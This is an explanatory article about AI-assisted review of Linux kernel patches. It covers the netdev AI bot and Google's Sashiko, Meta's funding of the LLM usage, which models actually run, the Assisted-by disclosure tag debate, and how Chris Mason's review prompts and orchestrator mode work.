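# AI Patch Review in the Linux Kernel and Meta's Part in It

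## How a Linux kernel patch is reviewed

In October 2026, the technology site Hackaday published Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, which reported that the Linux kernel project had secured a budget for reviewing code with Meta's AI models. The report relied on an August email from Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code. As quoted by davidgerard on social media, the email thanks Meta for "LLM budget and access", which does not necessarily mean that the models are Meta's own. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind today's chatbots.) The questions are whose models review the kernel's code, who pays for them, how the tools work, how their comments reach the people who wrote the code, how often the comments are right, and whether the kernel's developers welcome them.

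The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It divides memory and processor time among programs and operates the disks, screens and network cards. Android phones and most of the world's servers run on it. Anyone may read its source code and propose changes. In November 2026 the code had about 41.6 million lines, including blank lines and comments, according to Rudra's *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who began the project in 1991, still decides what goes in, mostly by delegating to other people.

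### From an email to Torvalds's tree

A patch is a proposed change to the kernel, written as a short text that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add and explains why. Suppose an engineer at a network card company wants the card's driver (the kernel code that operates the card) to reject a settings table with the wrong version number. The engineer edits a copy of the source code and uses git, a version-tracking program, to turn the edit into an email. A bigger change would be sent as several related patches, called a series.

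Kernel developers review changes on public mailing lists, while most software projects do it on a website. The MAINTAINERS file in the kernel source shows who is responsible for each part of the kernel, called a subsystem, and which list they read. The networking subsystem and its list are both called netdev. The kernel document *maintainer netdev* tells netdev contributors to break up any series of more than 15 patches and to wait at least 24 hours before posting a new version.

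Once the patch is on the list, anyone there can review it by replying to the email and typing comments between the quoted lines of code. Only the subsystem's maintainers can accept or refuse it. They are usually also the subsystem's busiest reviewers, and they write patches of their own that somebody else has to review. The author answers the comments, changes the code and posts a new version, and may have to do this several times. A small fix can get through quickly, while a large and disputed change can take years, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*. A satisfied reviewer replies with a "Reviewed-by" line that includes their name, and the line stays with the patch permanently.

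If a maintainer accepts the patch, they record it as a commit in their tree, a separate copy of the kernel source that holds changes waiting to go to Torvalds. Another tree, linux-next, combines the subsystem trees so that developers can see early whether their changes conflict. Every two or three months, Torvalds opens a merge window of about two weeks, and the maintainers email him pull requests, which are requests to merge the changes they have collected. Kicinski's *[GIT PULL] Networking for v7.2-rc1*, sent on 25 June 2026, gives the address of the networking tree and the commits at which the batch begins and ends, followed by a summary that starts with regressions, meaning things that used to work and had stopped. After the window closes, Torvalds publishes a test version about once a week for six to ten weeks, accepting almost only fixes, and then releases the new kernel.

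Only Torvalds can merge code into the mainline, the official version of the kernel. He reads little of it line by line. Of the more than 9,500 patches in an older release, 2.6.38, he chose 112 himself. For the rest he trusted the maintainers, who had in turn trusted the maintainers of smaller trees below them. The Linux kernel documentation calls this arrangement the "chain of trust". A mistake that gets past the mailing list and the first maintainer has a good chance of reaching the mainline, because the people further up mostly do not review the code again.

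### What reviewers look for

A reviewer judges whether the kernel needs the change at all, whether it belongs in this driver or somewhere more general, and whether the explanation matches the code. The rest of the work is looking for bugs. A bug in an ordinary program usually harms only that program, but a kernel bug can crash the whole machine or let an attacker take it over.

Many bugs are in error paths, the code that runs only when something has gone wrong. The engineer's imaginary patch has such a bug. In the listing below, a plus sign marks each line the patch adds.

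```c
 static int load_table(struct device *dev)
 {
 	char *buf = kmalloc(4096, GFP_KERNEL);

 	if (!buf)
 		return -ENOMEM;

 	read_table(dev, buf);
+	if (buf[0] != TABLE_VERSION)
+		return -EINVAL;

 	apply_table(dev, buf);
 	kfree(buf);
 	return 0;
 }
```

The call to `kmalloc` reserves 4,096 bytes of memory, and the call to `kfree` releases them. Before the patch, every run that reserved the memory also released it. The new lines cause a memory leak because they leave the function early when the version number is wrong, without releasing the memory. One leak of this size does no harm, but the memory stays unavailable until the machine restarts, so somebody who can make the card present a bad table repeatedly can use up all the memory. The usual repair is to have the new check save the error code and jump to the `kfree` line instead of returning immediately.

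To see the leak, the reviewer has to read the two added lines together with the `kmalloc` four lines of code above, and has to know that the caller of `kmalloc` must free the memory. Memory allocated with `devm_kmalloc` is instead tied to the device, and the kernel frees it automatically when the driver detaches from the device. If `load_table` had used `devm_kmalloc` and dropped its own `kfree`, the same two added lines would be correct, and a reviewer who reported a leak would be reporting a problem that doesn't exist, a false positive.

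Real drivers have this kind of bug too. In October 2026, the netdev maintainers accepted a fix for gve, the driver for Google's virtual network card. In one of its modes, the driver had failed to free a buffer when the card reported an error in incoming data.

### What automatic checks catch and miss

Kernel developers had plenty of automatic checks before LLMs. Kharat (2026), in *Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions?*, listed the ones a careful author runs before posting a network driver: the script checkpatch for coding style, the compiler with extra warnings turned on and a separate checker alongside it, a format check on the comments that document each function, and a final check of the patch series with b4, a tool for preparing and sending patches. Netdev runs more checks once the patch arrives. Slides from the netdev track at the Linux Plumbers Conference (LPC,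 2025) show build testing, style checkers, and test programs that run on both simulated devices and real hardware. In April 2026 the hardware lab had machines with four models of network card from Broadcom, Nvidia and Intel, and tests there had already caught a number of problems.

The engineer's patch would probably pass most of these checks. It is valid C, so it compiles, and its indentation is correct, so checkpatch reports no problem. A test with a working card never runs the new branch, because a working card supplies a table with the right version. Even if a test supplied a bad table, the function would correctly return an error, and the leak would be detected only if someone had also turned on the kernel's leak detector.

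Older programs called static analysers trace the possible routes through a function without running it, and a good one could well find a leak as plain as this. But somebody has to write each rule into the program. It can have a rule that pairs `kmalloc` with `kfree` and still have none for a convention that one driver's developers keep in their heads or explained once in a comment. This gap first drew networking developers to LLMs. An early talk at the networking conference Netdev 0x18 listed as one advantage that LLMs can pick up "semantic subtleties beyond syntactic correctness", meaning errors in what the code means rather than in how it is written. The talk proposed using LLMs to spare human reviewers the more routine comments, not to replace them.

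### Why reviewers' time is scarce

The number of patches has grown much faster than the number of people able to judge them. Around 2020, a typical release contained about 13,000 changes. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that Linux 7.3, released on 18 October 2026, contained 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of whom were first-time contributors. The merge window for 7.4, which closed two weeks later, was even larger. Torvalds counted almost 20,000 commits, compared with the usual 15,000 or so, and attributed most of the increase to AI tools. Phoronix, a Linux news site, has counted every window the same way. *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (Slashdot, 2026) reproduces its figures, which rose from 12,468 for Linux 7.0 to 19,671 for Linux 7.4 a little over eight months later.

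Commits count only the patches that got in, but reviewers also have to read patches that were never merged and every earlier version of those that were. Kicinski (2026), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 7.1* reported about 150 patches arriving on netdev each working day in the spring of 2026, while the core networking maintainers committed 1,531 changes over the cycle of about nine weeks, or about 34 per working day. Reviewers therefore had four or five patches to read for each one accepted. The ratio is approximate because some patches posted to netdev end up in other subsystems' trees.

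A few people do most of the reviewing. Kicinski scores each participant by roughly the number of patches they reviewed minus the number they posted. In that cycle, his own score was 769, the next reviewer's was 440, and the fifth-highest was 73. Only 42.9% of changes had a review from someone outside the author's company, the lowest share on record, and the average patch went through 10% more versions than in the 6.18 cycle late in 2025. The list also had more newcomers, who need more help; 107 people without any commits posted, up from 76. In response to the load, netdev now gives lower priority to companies whose employees post more than they review, and they can wait up to two days longer for a review.

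Review records are less complete across the kernel as a whole. Corbet (2026) found in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* that 54% of the commits in that release had a Reviewed-by line and 9.4% had a line crediting a tester. The first figure probably understates how many patches are reviewed, because a maintainer can read a patch closely and apply it without adding a Reviewed-by line.

### LLMs, prompts and agents

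To make an LLM, a company trains a program on an enormous amount of text, including source code, to predict what comes next, then trains it further to follow instructions. The text a user gives the LLM is called the prompt. For a review, the prompt contains the patch and directions, which might be as short as "look for bugs in this change" or include many pages on how kernel code handles memory and locks. The LLM then writes comments much like those a human reviewer would write.

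An LLM given only the patch has the same information as a reviewer who has only the email. A patch normally shows a few unchanged lines around each edit, so in a function longer than `load_table`, it could easily leave out the `kmalloc` call. Developers therefore run the LLM as an agent, inside a program that lets it search the code and act in steps. The LLM might first request the whole of `load_table`, which the program fetches and adds to the LLM's input. It might next request `read_table`, to check whether that function stores the buffer's address somewhere for another part of the driver to free later, and then the places that call `load_table`. When it has enough information, it writes its comment or concludes that it has nothing to report.

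Each step costs money because the companies that run LLMs generally charge by the amount of text going in and out. Kicinski thought in April that more research by the LLMs would prevent many of their mistakes, but the prompts netdev was using already took up its entire budget.

### Writing patches, hunting for bugs, reviewing proposals

News about AI and the kernel often mixes several activities that have little to do with one another. For example, half of Posch's article is about how people write patches, and the other half is about review. The first half covers the Assisted-by tag, a line in which authors disclose that an AI tool helped make a patch.

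When AI writes a patch, an LLM produces or drafts the new code and a person submits it. Kernel developers were doubtful about this for much of 2026. In March, Corbet (2026) in *Development tools* called the ability of LLMs to generate kernel code "unproven at best", but considered their ability to find obscure problems in human code reasonably well demonstrated. In an email exchange the following month, *Re: [GIT PULL] Networking deletions for 7.1*, one developer wondered how many of the problems found in AI reviews would be simple enough for the LLM to fix as well. Another guessed fewer than half, and considered the LLMs of the time "definitely worse at code generation". By November, Torvalds was describing a growing number of patches suggested by AI tools, though Rudra adds that these are often rewritten.

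Bug hunting starts from code that is already in the kernel, some of it decades old. Someone asks an AI tool what is wrong with a driver, and the result is a bug report, or a patch if the finder also fixes the bug. When Torvalds released Linux 7.0 in April, he suspected that AI tools would "keep finding corner cases for us for a while", according to the announcement reprinted in CNX Software's *Linux 7.0 Release* (2026). TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reported in August that people wrote the resulting fixes and sent them through the maintainers as usual. Bug hunting and patch writing therefore both add to the number of patches that somebody has to read.

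AI review is meant to help with that pile. An LLM checks a newly proposed patch for faults, whether a person or an AI wrote it, before a maintainer decides whether to accept it. In practice this can turn into bug hunting, because an LLM that reads the code around a patch will sometimes find a years-old fault that the patch's author did not introduce. But Kicinski thanked Meta for a budget to run AI reviews of newly proposed patches.

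## What Hackaday reported, who pays and whose models run

The Hackaday headline combines two events that happened almost two months apart. Kicinski sent the message thanking Meta on 18 August 2026. Sasha Levin, another kernel developer, proposed dropping the Assisted-by requirement on 9 October, six days before the article appeared. Kicinski's message was almost certainly not a follow-up to Torvalds's July post defending AI tools, although Posch linked to that post and described the message that way. Torvalds wrote the post during an argument about Sashiko, an AI review system built at Google, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*. Kicinski seems to have been sending Torvalds the networking changes for Linux 7.3, because the message's words "completely overwhelmed" also appear in Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Network Changes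 Merged But Developers "Completely Overwhelmed" Due To AI/LLMs*.

### What Kicinski wrote in August

According to Posch, the kernel project had secured a budget for "Meta's LLMs", was using them to review patches and to create and edit commit messages, and was running several frontier models on each patch to weed out confabulations. (A frontier model is one of the most capable LLMs available at a given time. A confabulation, more often called a hallucination, is something an LLM makes up, such as a leak in a function that frees its memory correctly.)

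Posch was right that the reviews use several models. In the passage that davidgerard quotes, Kicinski writes that the budget is enough "to run reviews with multiple frontier models on each patch", and that this eliminates some hallucinations. But the headline applies the arrangement to the whole kernel. Kicinski was writing for the networking maintainers, so the arrangement covers only their subsystem and its mailing list.

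The quoted passage does not establish that the models were Meta's own, as "Meta's LLMs" implies. Kicinski thanks Meta for "LLM budget and access", and both words match complaints from four months earlier. In April, Kicinski's *netdev development stats for 7.1* (2026) described LLMs as "expensive and/or capacity constrained", the latter meaning that the companies running them limit how much a customer can use. The thanks would fit whether Meta solved both problems by paying for other companies' models, by letting netdev use one of Meta's models, or by doing some of each.

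The claim about commit messages is half right. A commit message is the explanation that stays with a change in the kernel's history, and maintainers often tidy it before they accept a patch. Someone replying to davidgerard quoted a second passage from Kicinski, about shifting focus to letting LLMs take care of "the busy work", which includes managing patchwork (the website where maintainers track the state of each patch), automating common complaints about process, and editing commit messages. Kicinski therefore does mention editing, but as something to start doing. He doesn't mention LLMs writing commit messages from scratch in either passage.

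Posch left out the bigger step at the end of the same list, which is "maybe applying patches" that already have a Reviewed-by line from people the maintainers trust. One commenter objected that the kernel's developers should have learned from the XZ Utils backdoor, a 2024 attack in which a contributor spent years earning trust and then hid malicious code in a widely used compression tool. The objection is to relying on a known reviewer's word, which human maintainers also do. But a human can check a patch one last time before applying it, and an LLM doing the job would have to be good enough to replace that check.

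### Which models have run

Netdev began running AI reviews on every submission during the 7.0 development cycle, in the winter of 2025–26, according to Kicinski's *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)* (2026). The service, known as the netdev AI bot, used the review prompts, open-source instructions that Chris Mason of Meta started. The prompts work with different companies' LLMs, so Mason's involvement does not show whose model reviewed the patches.

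Other emails show which models the two services used in the spring. On 17 March 2026, Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced that Sashiko was reviewing patches with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. On 6 April, in a discussion about documenting the two services, Buchwitz (2026), in *docs*, listed Claude Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for the netdev AI bot and Gemini for Sashiko. Kicinski confirmed this on 28 April, after Kharat asked which system was producing the reviews on the list. He wrote that Google's Sashiko ran on Gemini and "ours runs on Claude". "Ours" suggests that netdev was by then running its own copy of Sashiko too.

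In the spring, Meta employees had written the prompts and were helping to run the service, but netdev's own reviews used an Anthropic model.

The only sign of a Meta model reviewing kernel code is a remark by Kicinski (2026) in *Networking deletions for 7.1*, dated 23 April. Kicinski wrote that Gemini was good at spotting misuse of the DMA API, the kernel functions that drivers use to let a device read and write memory directly. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and "whatever the Meta one is called externally" all missed those bugs. Kicinski had apparently seen a Meta model review kernel code and knew it by an internal name. That could easily have happened in a trial inside Meta, and five days later the only model Kicinski named for netdev's own reviews was Claude.

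The quoted parts of the August message don't name the "multiple frontier models". No known statement from the netdev maintainers since then identifies them or shows that a Meta model such as Muse Spark is among them. They are most likely Claude, Gemini and a model from OpenAI. In April, Kicinski had wanted to use "all three of the major LLM models". The email to Kharat didn't list them, but the products Kicinski could name that week came from those three companies. Kicinski wanted several models because they found different bugs, so netdev is unlikely to have replaced them all with models from one company. A Meta model could still be among them, which would make "uses Meta AI" partly true, but so far there is evidence only that netdev uses Meta's money.

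### Who writes, hosts and pays for each service

An AI review needs a program that collects patches and sends them out, instructions for the LLM, and the LLM itself, which normally runs in a large data centre and is billed per use. Different organisations provide these parts, and press reports have tended not to distinguish between them. Posch's article, for instance, introduces Sashiko and then discusses Meta's budget without mentioning that Sashiko comes from Google.

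| Service | Who wrote it | Where it runs | Who pays for the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review prompts | Chris Mason of Meta began them; open source | Wherever somebody uses them | Whoever runs the review |
| NIPA, netdev's automatic patch-testing system | Netdev developers | The netdev foundation's machines; Meta's until early 2026 | Does not apply: it passes patches on for AI review |
| Netdev AI bot | Netdev developers, using Mason's prompts | Netdev's bot site; owner of the machines not stated | Unnamed company sponsors in April 2026; Meta by August |
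| Sashiko's public service | Roman Gushchin and colleagues at Google; the Linux Foundation owns the project | Google's infrastructure | Google |

In his announcement, Gushchin says the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports kernel development, now owns the project, and he thanks Google for the computing power and infrastructure. Google therefore pays for the service everybody uses, but the program's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy it, change it and run their own service.

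Netdev has made a similar change to its testing machines. NIPA used to run on Meta's systems, but in February 2026 Kicinski announced that netdev had finished moving it to machines belonging to the netdev foundation, which is separate from Meta. A shortage of memory chips delayed the delivery of further machines, and developer Dawid Osuchowski noticed that links to netdev's older statistics had stopped working. Kicinski explained that the move had broken them and offered to regenerate the files. The damage was small, but the move was planned and the same people were in charge before and after it.

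Meta also contributes the work of its employees, including Kicinski and Mason. In the 7.1 cycle, Meta had the highest review score (reviews minus postings) of any company on netdev, with 556. Red Hat was next with 496. Kicinski alone scored 769, so Meta's other developers together posted more than they reviewed. By this measure, Meta's biggest contribution to review on netdev is Kicinski's working time, which it was already providing before it paid for any extra models.

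### What Meta's money changed

In the April email to Kharat, Kicinski wrote that ideally somebody would run Sashiko on each of the three major models, then make another pass to combine the results. "We can't do this at netdev today because it's cost prohibitive," Kicinski wrote. Sixteen weeks later, netdev had the budget to run several models on every patch.

Gushchin (2026), in *Networking deletions for 7.1*, also wanted this, writing that in a perfect world reviews would use all the best models and combine their findings. Gushchin works at Google, which supplied Sashiko's computing power, so the obstacle wasn't unique to netdev.

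There is no known public figure for Meta's budget, the price of one review or the number of tokens a review uses. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit by which LLM companies usually charge.) At the spring's rate of about 150 patches per working day, having one model read each patch once takes 150 runs a day. Three models take 450, and a pass to combine the results for each patch brings the total to 600. If every run cost a dollar, which is an invented price, the one-model setup would cost about $37,500 a year and the three-model setup about $150,000. A real review could easily cost several times more or less, and a long patch costs more than a short one. At almost any plausible price, Meta could easily afford the reviews, but a mailing list with no income would find it hard to pay for them.

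In April, money was short even for one model. Kicinski wanted to make each run cheaper by building tools that give the LLM the information it needs instead of making it search. That would take engineering time, which was also scarce. A bigger budget lets netdev put off some of this work, but the delay costs more as the list gets busier.

Meta may not have been the first company to help. In his April report, Kicinski was already grateful for "companies willing to sponsor the LLM tokens", but he didn't name them. The August message shows that Meta paid for, or arranged, enough additional use for several models to review each patch, but not whether the earlier sponsors are still contributing.

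### If a sponsor stops paying

The software would remain available because the prompts and Sashiko are open source. Sashiko can also use LLMs from more than one company, although in March Gushchin had tested it mostly with Gemini and only slightly with Claude. The maintainers could keep the programs, the instructions and everything they had learned about using them, but they would lose the ability to run them on every patch.

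If Meta withdrew and nobody replaced it, netdev would probably return to roughly its position in April, with one model reviewing each patch and no budget for more. If Google withdrew from Sashiko, the effect would be wider, because Sashiko's public service reviews patches from the main kernel mailing list and several others. The Linux Foundation would still own the code, but somebody else would have to provide the computing power.

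Contributors could end up paying part of the cost. In April, netdev was already recommending that individual contributors run the review prompts themselves. Those with paid access to an LLM's API could run Sashiko, which Kicinski thought generally did better. Kicinski had also tried connecting Sashiko to the command-line coding tools that many developers already have, but in limited experiments this did worse than the prompts alone. An engineer at a company can probably get the employer to pay for API access, but a volunteer might have to do without it, and the volunteer's patches would then reach the maintainers with more bugs.

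The loss would also be worse if people had stopped reviewing in the meantime. In February, Kicinski described discouraging human participation as "my main concern" about AI reviews. The share of changes reviewed by somebody from another company had slipped by 2%, and Kicinski hoped the decline had nothing to do with AI. The share fell again in the next cycle, to the lowest on record. The figures can't show whether AI contributed, because they only count the changes that got such a review.

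Some critics object to the sponsorship itself. A commenter replying to davidgerard compared it to a protection racket, in which the companies that flood the kernel with AI-written patches then supply the solution. The criticism has some basis, since Kicinski partly blames AI tools for the maintainers' workload. But if the models are mostly Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's, Meta is paying its competitors to help review code that Meta itself depends on, and that dependence is a fairly ordinary reason for a company to support the kernel. There is also no sign that the payment buys Meta faster reviews. Netdev decides whose patches can wait using a ranking based on how much a company's people review, and Meta was already at the top of it.

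### The Assisted-by tag

The other half of Hackaday's headline concerns the Assisted-by tag, which authors use to disclose that AI helped them write a patch. Netdev's AI reviews run on every submission, tagged or not, so removing the tag requirement would not affect which models run or who pays for them. Some maintainers do use the tag when reviewing, to decide how to read a patch.

From the start, kernel developers disagreed about disclosing the use of AI. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported that Levin and another developer wanted a tag during the 2025 debate. Konstantin Ryabitsev preferred to put the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a patch series, and Kicinski argued that the information mattered only during review. Attendees at that year's Maintainers Summit agreed that patch authors should disclose their use of AI, and Levin turned the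 agreement into a guide in *docs* for AI tools and the people who use them.

The guide came out with Linux 7.0. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) describes its main rules. Code written with AI must comply with the kernel's licence. An AI tool may not add a Signed-off-by line, because with that line a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. And the patch should name the tool and the model version, in this form:

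```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

(Coccinelle and sparse are older code-checking tools, and the guide uses them as examples.)

By July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, had complained that naming models in the tag gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers almost no information, and the documentation maintainer had accepted a change to a plain "Assisted-by: LLM". Koolstra (2026), in *coding-assistants*, thought this missed the point because what mattered was the job the LLM had done, and asked whether developers were also going to tag Sashiko or any other AI review tool. The rule is unclear about such tools, because an author who corrects a patch after reading an AI review has had help from an LLM, even if they typed every line themselves.

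On 2 July, Layton (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed removing the requirement altogether. Layton is one of the developers Kicinski's statistics count under Meta. In the discussion that followed, also titled *Documentation*, one developer had no interest in statistics about AI use but wanted the tag to help decide how to review a patch. Another replied that a cover letter could do this better, because it has room to explain how the author used the LLM. The requirement was still in place when Levin, who had written the guide, proposed removing it in October.

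Levin argued that the tag hadn't worked. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test version had the tag, while developers believed that far more people were using AI. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. A maintainer therefore learns very little from a missing tag, and the tag may mostly identify authors who are careful enough to follow the rules. Levin's patch would delete the requirement from the documentation and remove the code that handles the tag from checkpatch, the style-checking script.

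Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, had wanted to keep the tag but now supported removing it. Laurent Pinchart answered that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied sharply that the kernel would not have rules against using particular tools, and that developers should understand what they submit. This only partly answers Pinchart, because a project can allow a tool and still ask people to say they used it.

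The maintainers did still want this information. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes LWN's report that they had agreed to move it from the permanent record to the cover letter. LPAR objects that nobody will then be able to tell whether an LLM introduced a bug, and that companies may find it easier to escape the kernel's licence, since US copyright doesn't protect AI-generated material. Both worries are reasonable, but the tag gave little protection against either problem, because most changes didn't have it and it never marked which lines an LLM had written.

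Posch's headline said the requirement had been removed, but the article said only that its removal seemed certain to proceed. On 16 October, Linuxiac reported that several prominent maintainers supported Levin's patch but that nobody had merged it. A day later, Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) presented the new rule as already in force. On 26 October, Antipov's *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ. Главное, чтобы разработчик понимал результат* (2026) still used the future tense in its headline, saying that Linux "will stop asking" whether AI wrote the code. None of these reports describes Levin's patch being merged, so the best-supported account is that the maintainers had decided to drop the requirement but had not yet done so by mid-October.

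## The instructions that tell a model how to review

Chris Mason's review prompts are text files on GitHub. They are written in ordinary English, so netdev can switch models fairly easily. Both the netdev AI bot and Sashiko use them, but Buchwitz pointed out in April 2026 that the two would still give different results, partly because they used different models. According to its description, Sashiko also combines the prompts with its own review procedure.

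### Where the prompts came from

Mason had a working set of prompts by December 2025, when kernel developers were discussing how to make the kernel's code easier to understand. Julia Lawall, one of the developers of Coccinelle, wanted a way to write down the invariants that developers keep in their heads. An invariant is a condition that must always be true when a piece of code runs, for example that the caller already holds a certain lock. *Re: Follow-up on Linux-kernel code accessibility* (Mason, 2025) is a reply to Theodore Ts'o, a file system developer, who had noticed that the prompts already recorded some invariants missing from the kernel's documentation. Ts'o added that Mason had originally written the prompts for Claude, but that they had also worked with two versions of Gemini.

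Mason's prompts are meant for finding bugs in proposed changes, not for documenting the kernel in general. They include facts about the kernel because an LLM needs them to find those bugs.

The BPF subsystem, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, was an early user of Mason's prompts. Its developers already ran automatic tests on patches sent to their list, and they added an LLM review that used the prompts. BPF and netdev track their patches in the same patchwork queue and work closely together, so netdev was an obvious next place to try them. In January, Mason was also running the prompts on memory management patches and expecting comments from that subsystem's developers.

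### What the files are for

The LLM starts with `kernel/review-core.md`, the core review procedure. NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally*, a help page on netdev's AI review site, gives the accompanying command, a request for "a deep dive regression analysis" of one commit. Such an analysis is a search for things that the patch would break, such as the freeing of memory in `load_table`. An LLM given the much vaguer request to "review this patch" could easily return a summary of the change and some advice about style, neither of which helps a maintainer much.

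By December, Mason had removed most of the step-by-step process from the prompts to focus them on how the kernel works. He hoped they would eventually become documentation useful to people as well as LLMs.

Most of those facts are in the subsystem notes, which are separate files with names like `networking.md`, `nfs.md` and `scheduler.md`. Memory management alone has six. The notes are needed because whether code is correct can depend on a rule stated somewhere else, so its appearance can mislead a reviewer. An LLM probably doesn't need a note about the `devm_kmalloc` rule, because the rule is old and thousands of drivers depend on it. A rule that applies to one subsystem, or that changed last month, is much more likely to need one. Because the notes are split by subsystem, an LLM can review a network driver without reading the six files about memory management.

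`false-positive-guide.md` is meant to stop the LLM from reporting bugs that aren't there. For this guide, the user also has to supply a range of commits, probably so that the LLM can look at the rest of the series. If one patch adds a function that reserves memory and the next adds the code that frees it, an LLM that saw only the first patch would report a leak, even though the series as a whole has none.

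The prompts also specify the form of the report. The LLM writes its findings to a file called `review-inline.txt`, laid out as an email reply. For the engineer's patch, the file might contain something like this:

```
> +	if (buf[0] != TABLE_VERSION)
> +		return -EINVAL;

Does this leak buf? The kmalloc() above reserved it, and this
return skips the kfree() at the end of load_table().
```

The author can see which lines the comment is about, as with a human review. The report goes in its own file, separate from everything else the LLM wrote while working, so a program can collect the finished review without searching for it.

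### The simple mode

There are two ways to run the prompts. In the simpler one, which NIPA AIR calls classic mode, one LLM does the whole review.

The user applies the patch to a copy of the kernel source, making it the latest commit, which git calls HEAD. They then start an LLM coding tool in that directory and tell it to read the core prompt and analyse HEAD. The LLM reads the patch and the relevant notes, looks up the surrounding code, investigates anything suspicious, checks its findings against the false-positive guide and writes the report. For `load_table`, the LLM would need to look up very little surrounding code.

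This gets expensive with large patches because an LLM retains nothing between requests. Whenever it requests another function, the program running it has to send back the whole conversation so far, including the patch. If a patch of 40,000 tokens needed 80 lookups, to use invented numbers, the patch alone would account for 3.2 million tokens of input, and everything the LLM had looked up would add to that. A long conversation also makes the LLM more likely to miss a detail from near the beginning.

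### Orc mode

On 30 January 2026, Mason (2026), in *[RFC] AI review prompt updates*, announced a second set of prompts that divide a review into tasks. They start from `orc.md`, whose name is probably short for "orchestrator", an agent that gives work to other agents.

The first step is a script, `create_changes.py`, which doesn't need an LLM. It breaks the patch into chunks and extracts the functions and data types the patch changes, along with a call graph, which shows which functions call which. If the user doesn't run the script, the prompts instruct the LLM to run it. The LLM can then load all of this in bulk, whereas in classic mode it has to find each piece itself. For the engineer's patch, the LLM would have all of `load_table` from the start, including the `kmalloc` call.

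Next, the main agent gives the tasks to sub-agents. Each sub-agent is a fresh LLM session with its own context window, the text that the LLM can take into account at one time. The tasks Mason listed were:

- reviewing the chunks of code
- checking earlier mailing list discussions
- checking Fixes tags, the lines that name the earlier change whose bug a patch repairs
- examining fixes for bugs found by syzkaller
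- writing the final report

The mailing list task runs only if the user has installed semcode, another of Mason's tools, which indexes the kernel's code and commits for the LLM to search. The task could help the LLM notice that a patch's author hadn't dealt with a reviewer's objection to an earlier version. The Fixes check is useful to netdev because netdev's rules require the tag on every bug fix, and a tag that names the wrong commit can mislead the people deciding which older kernels need the fix.

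Syzkaller is a program that makes huge numbers of semi-random requests to the kernel until something crashes. Its crash reports often leave the cause unclear, so a developer can write a tidy patch for a bug that doesn't exist. A review using the ordinary prompts wouldn't catch this, because it covers new bugs in the patch and, as Mason explained, not whether the idea behind the patch is correct. Mason added a separate check, suggested by fellow kernel developer Johannes Weiner, of whether the bug described in a syzkaller fix is real. He expected the check to need a lot of tuning but said it was already catching some good issues.

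Splitting the patch saves tokens because each sub-agent resends only its own part with each lookup. If the 40,000-token patch becomes eight chunks of 5,000 tokens, and each chunk needs ten lookups, the total is still 80 lookups, but the patch text now accounts for 400,000 tokens instead of 3.2 million. The script saves more tokens by making some lookups unnecessary.

The real saving is smaller, partly because sub-agents don't share what they find. If two files in a patch depend on the same function, two sub-agents may both have to load it. Each one also needs its own instructions. LLM companies usually charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the cost of this duplication, but also the cost of resending a large patch in classic mode. Mason thought it "kind of works out" and particularly wanted feedback on the cost. The extra agents would almost certainly be a waste on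 a two-line patch like the engineer's. NIPA AIR recommends orc mode for large or complex patches, or ones that change several files.

Mason also found that the new prompts caught more bugs, and Kicinski wrote two weeks later that they helped a lot with large submissions. According to Kicinski, AI reviews of the same patch can find different bugs because an LLM can think of endless possible problems and investigates them in a more or less random order until it stops. A more efficient agent gets through more of these problems in each run, which may be why the new prompts caught more bugs. Saving tokens can therefore improve the review as well as reduce the bill. Neither Mason nor Kicinski gave figures comparing the old and new prompts, but Mason left the old ones in place so that people could compare them.

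### Who checks the notes

The subsystem notes can cause mistakes as well as prevent them. If a note wrongly states that a function frees its argument, an LLM that relies on the note will miss real leaks and report correct code as a bug. Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory management maintainer, warned in January that documentation with subtle errors would be worse than none, and suggested requiring approval from maintainers with the right expertise. In the same discussion, Mason (2026) agreed and said that the goal had always been for each subsystem to own its notes. If a subsystem wasn't interested, Mason would include only details that were obviously correct, or not review its patches at all.

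By then, maintainers had contributed the scheduler and NFS notes, and people had reviewed the BPF and block storage notes before Mason added them. But in *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, Mason (2026) disclosed in April that AI had written most of the subsystem guides. He expected reviewers to find errors in them but thought they were accurate enough to be useful. Stoakes had not known this. He had just said that documentation absolutely needed expert input, and he had recently rejected some AI-written memory management documentation. Mason had linked to one of the memory management guides as an example, and Stoakes joked that he now felt compelled to edit it. Mason replied that this was the intention and that he hoped Stoakes would edit all six.

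This is a risky way to produce reference material, but experts are often more willing to correct a bad draft than to start from an empty page. It works only if they send corrections. *Citation Needed* (Tabba 2026), an abstract for a session at the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, describes two guides that did have a regular maintainer. Fuad Tabba of Google wrote them for arm64, the kernel's code for 64-bit Arm processors, and for KVM, the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines. The guides helped catch real bugs, but one claim had been wrong from the beginning and another had become wrong when the code changed.

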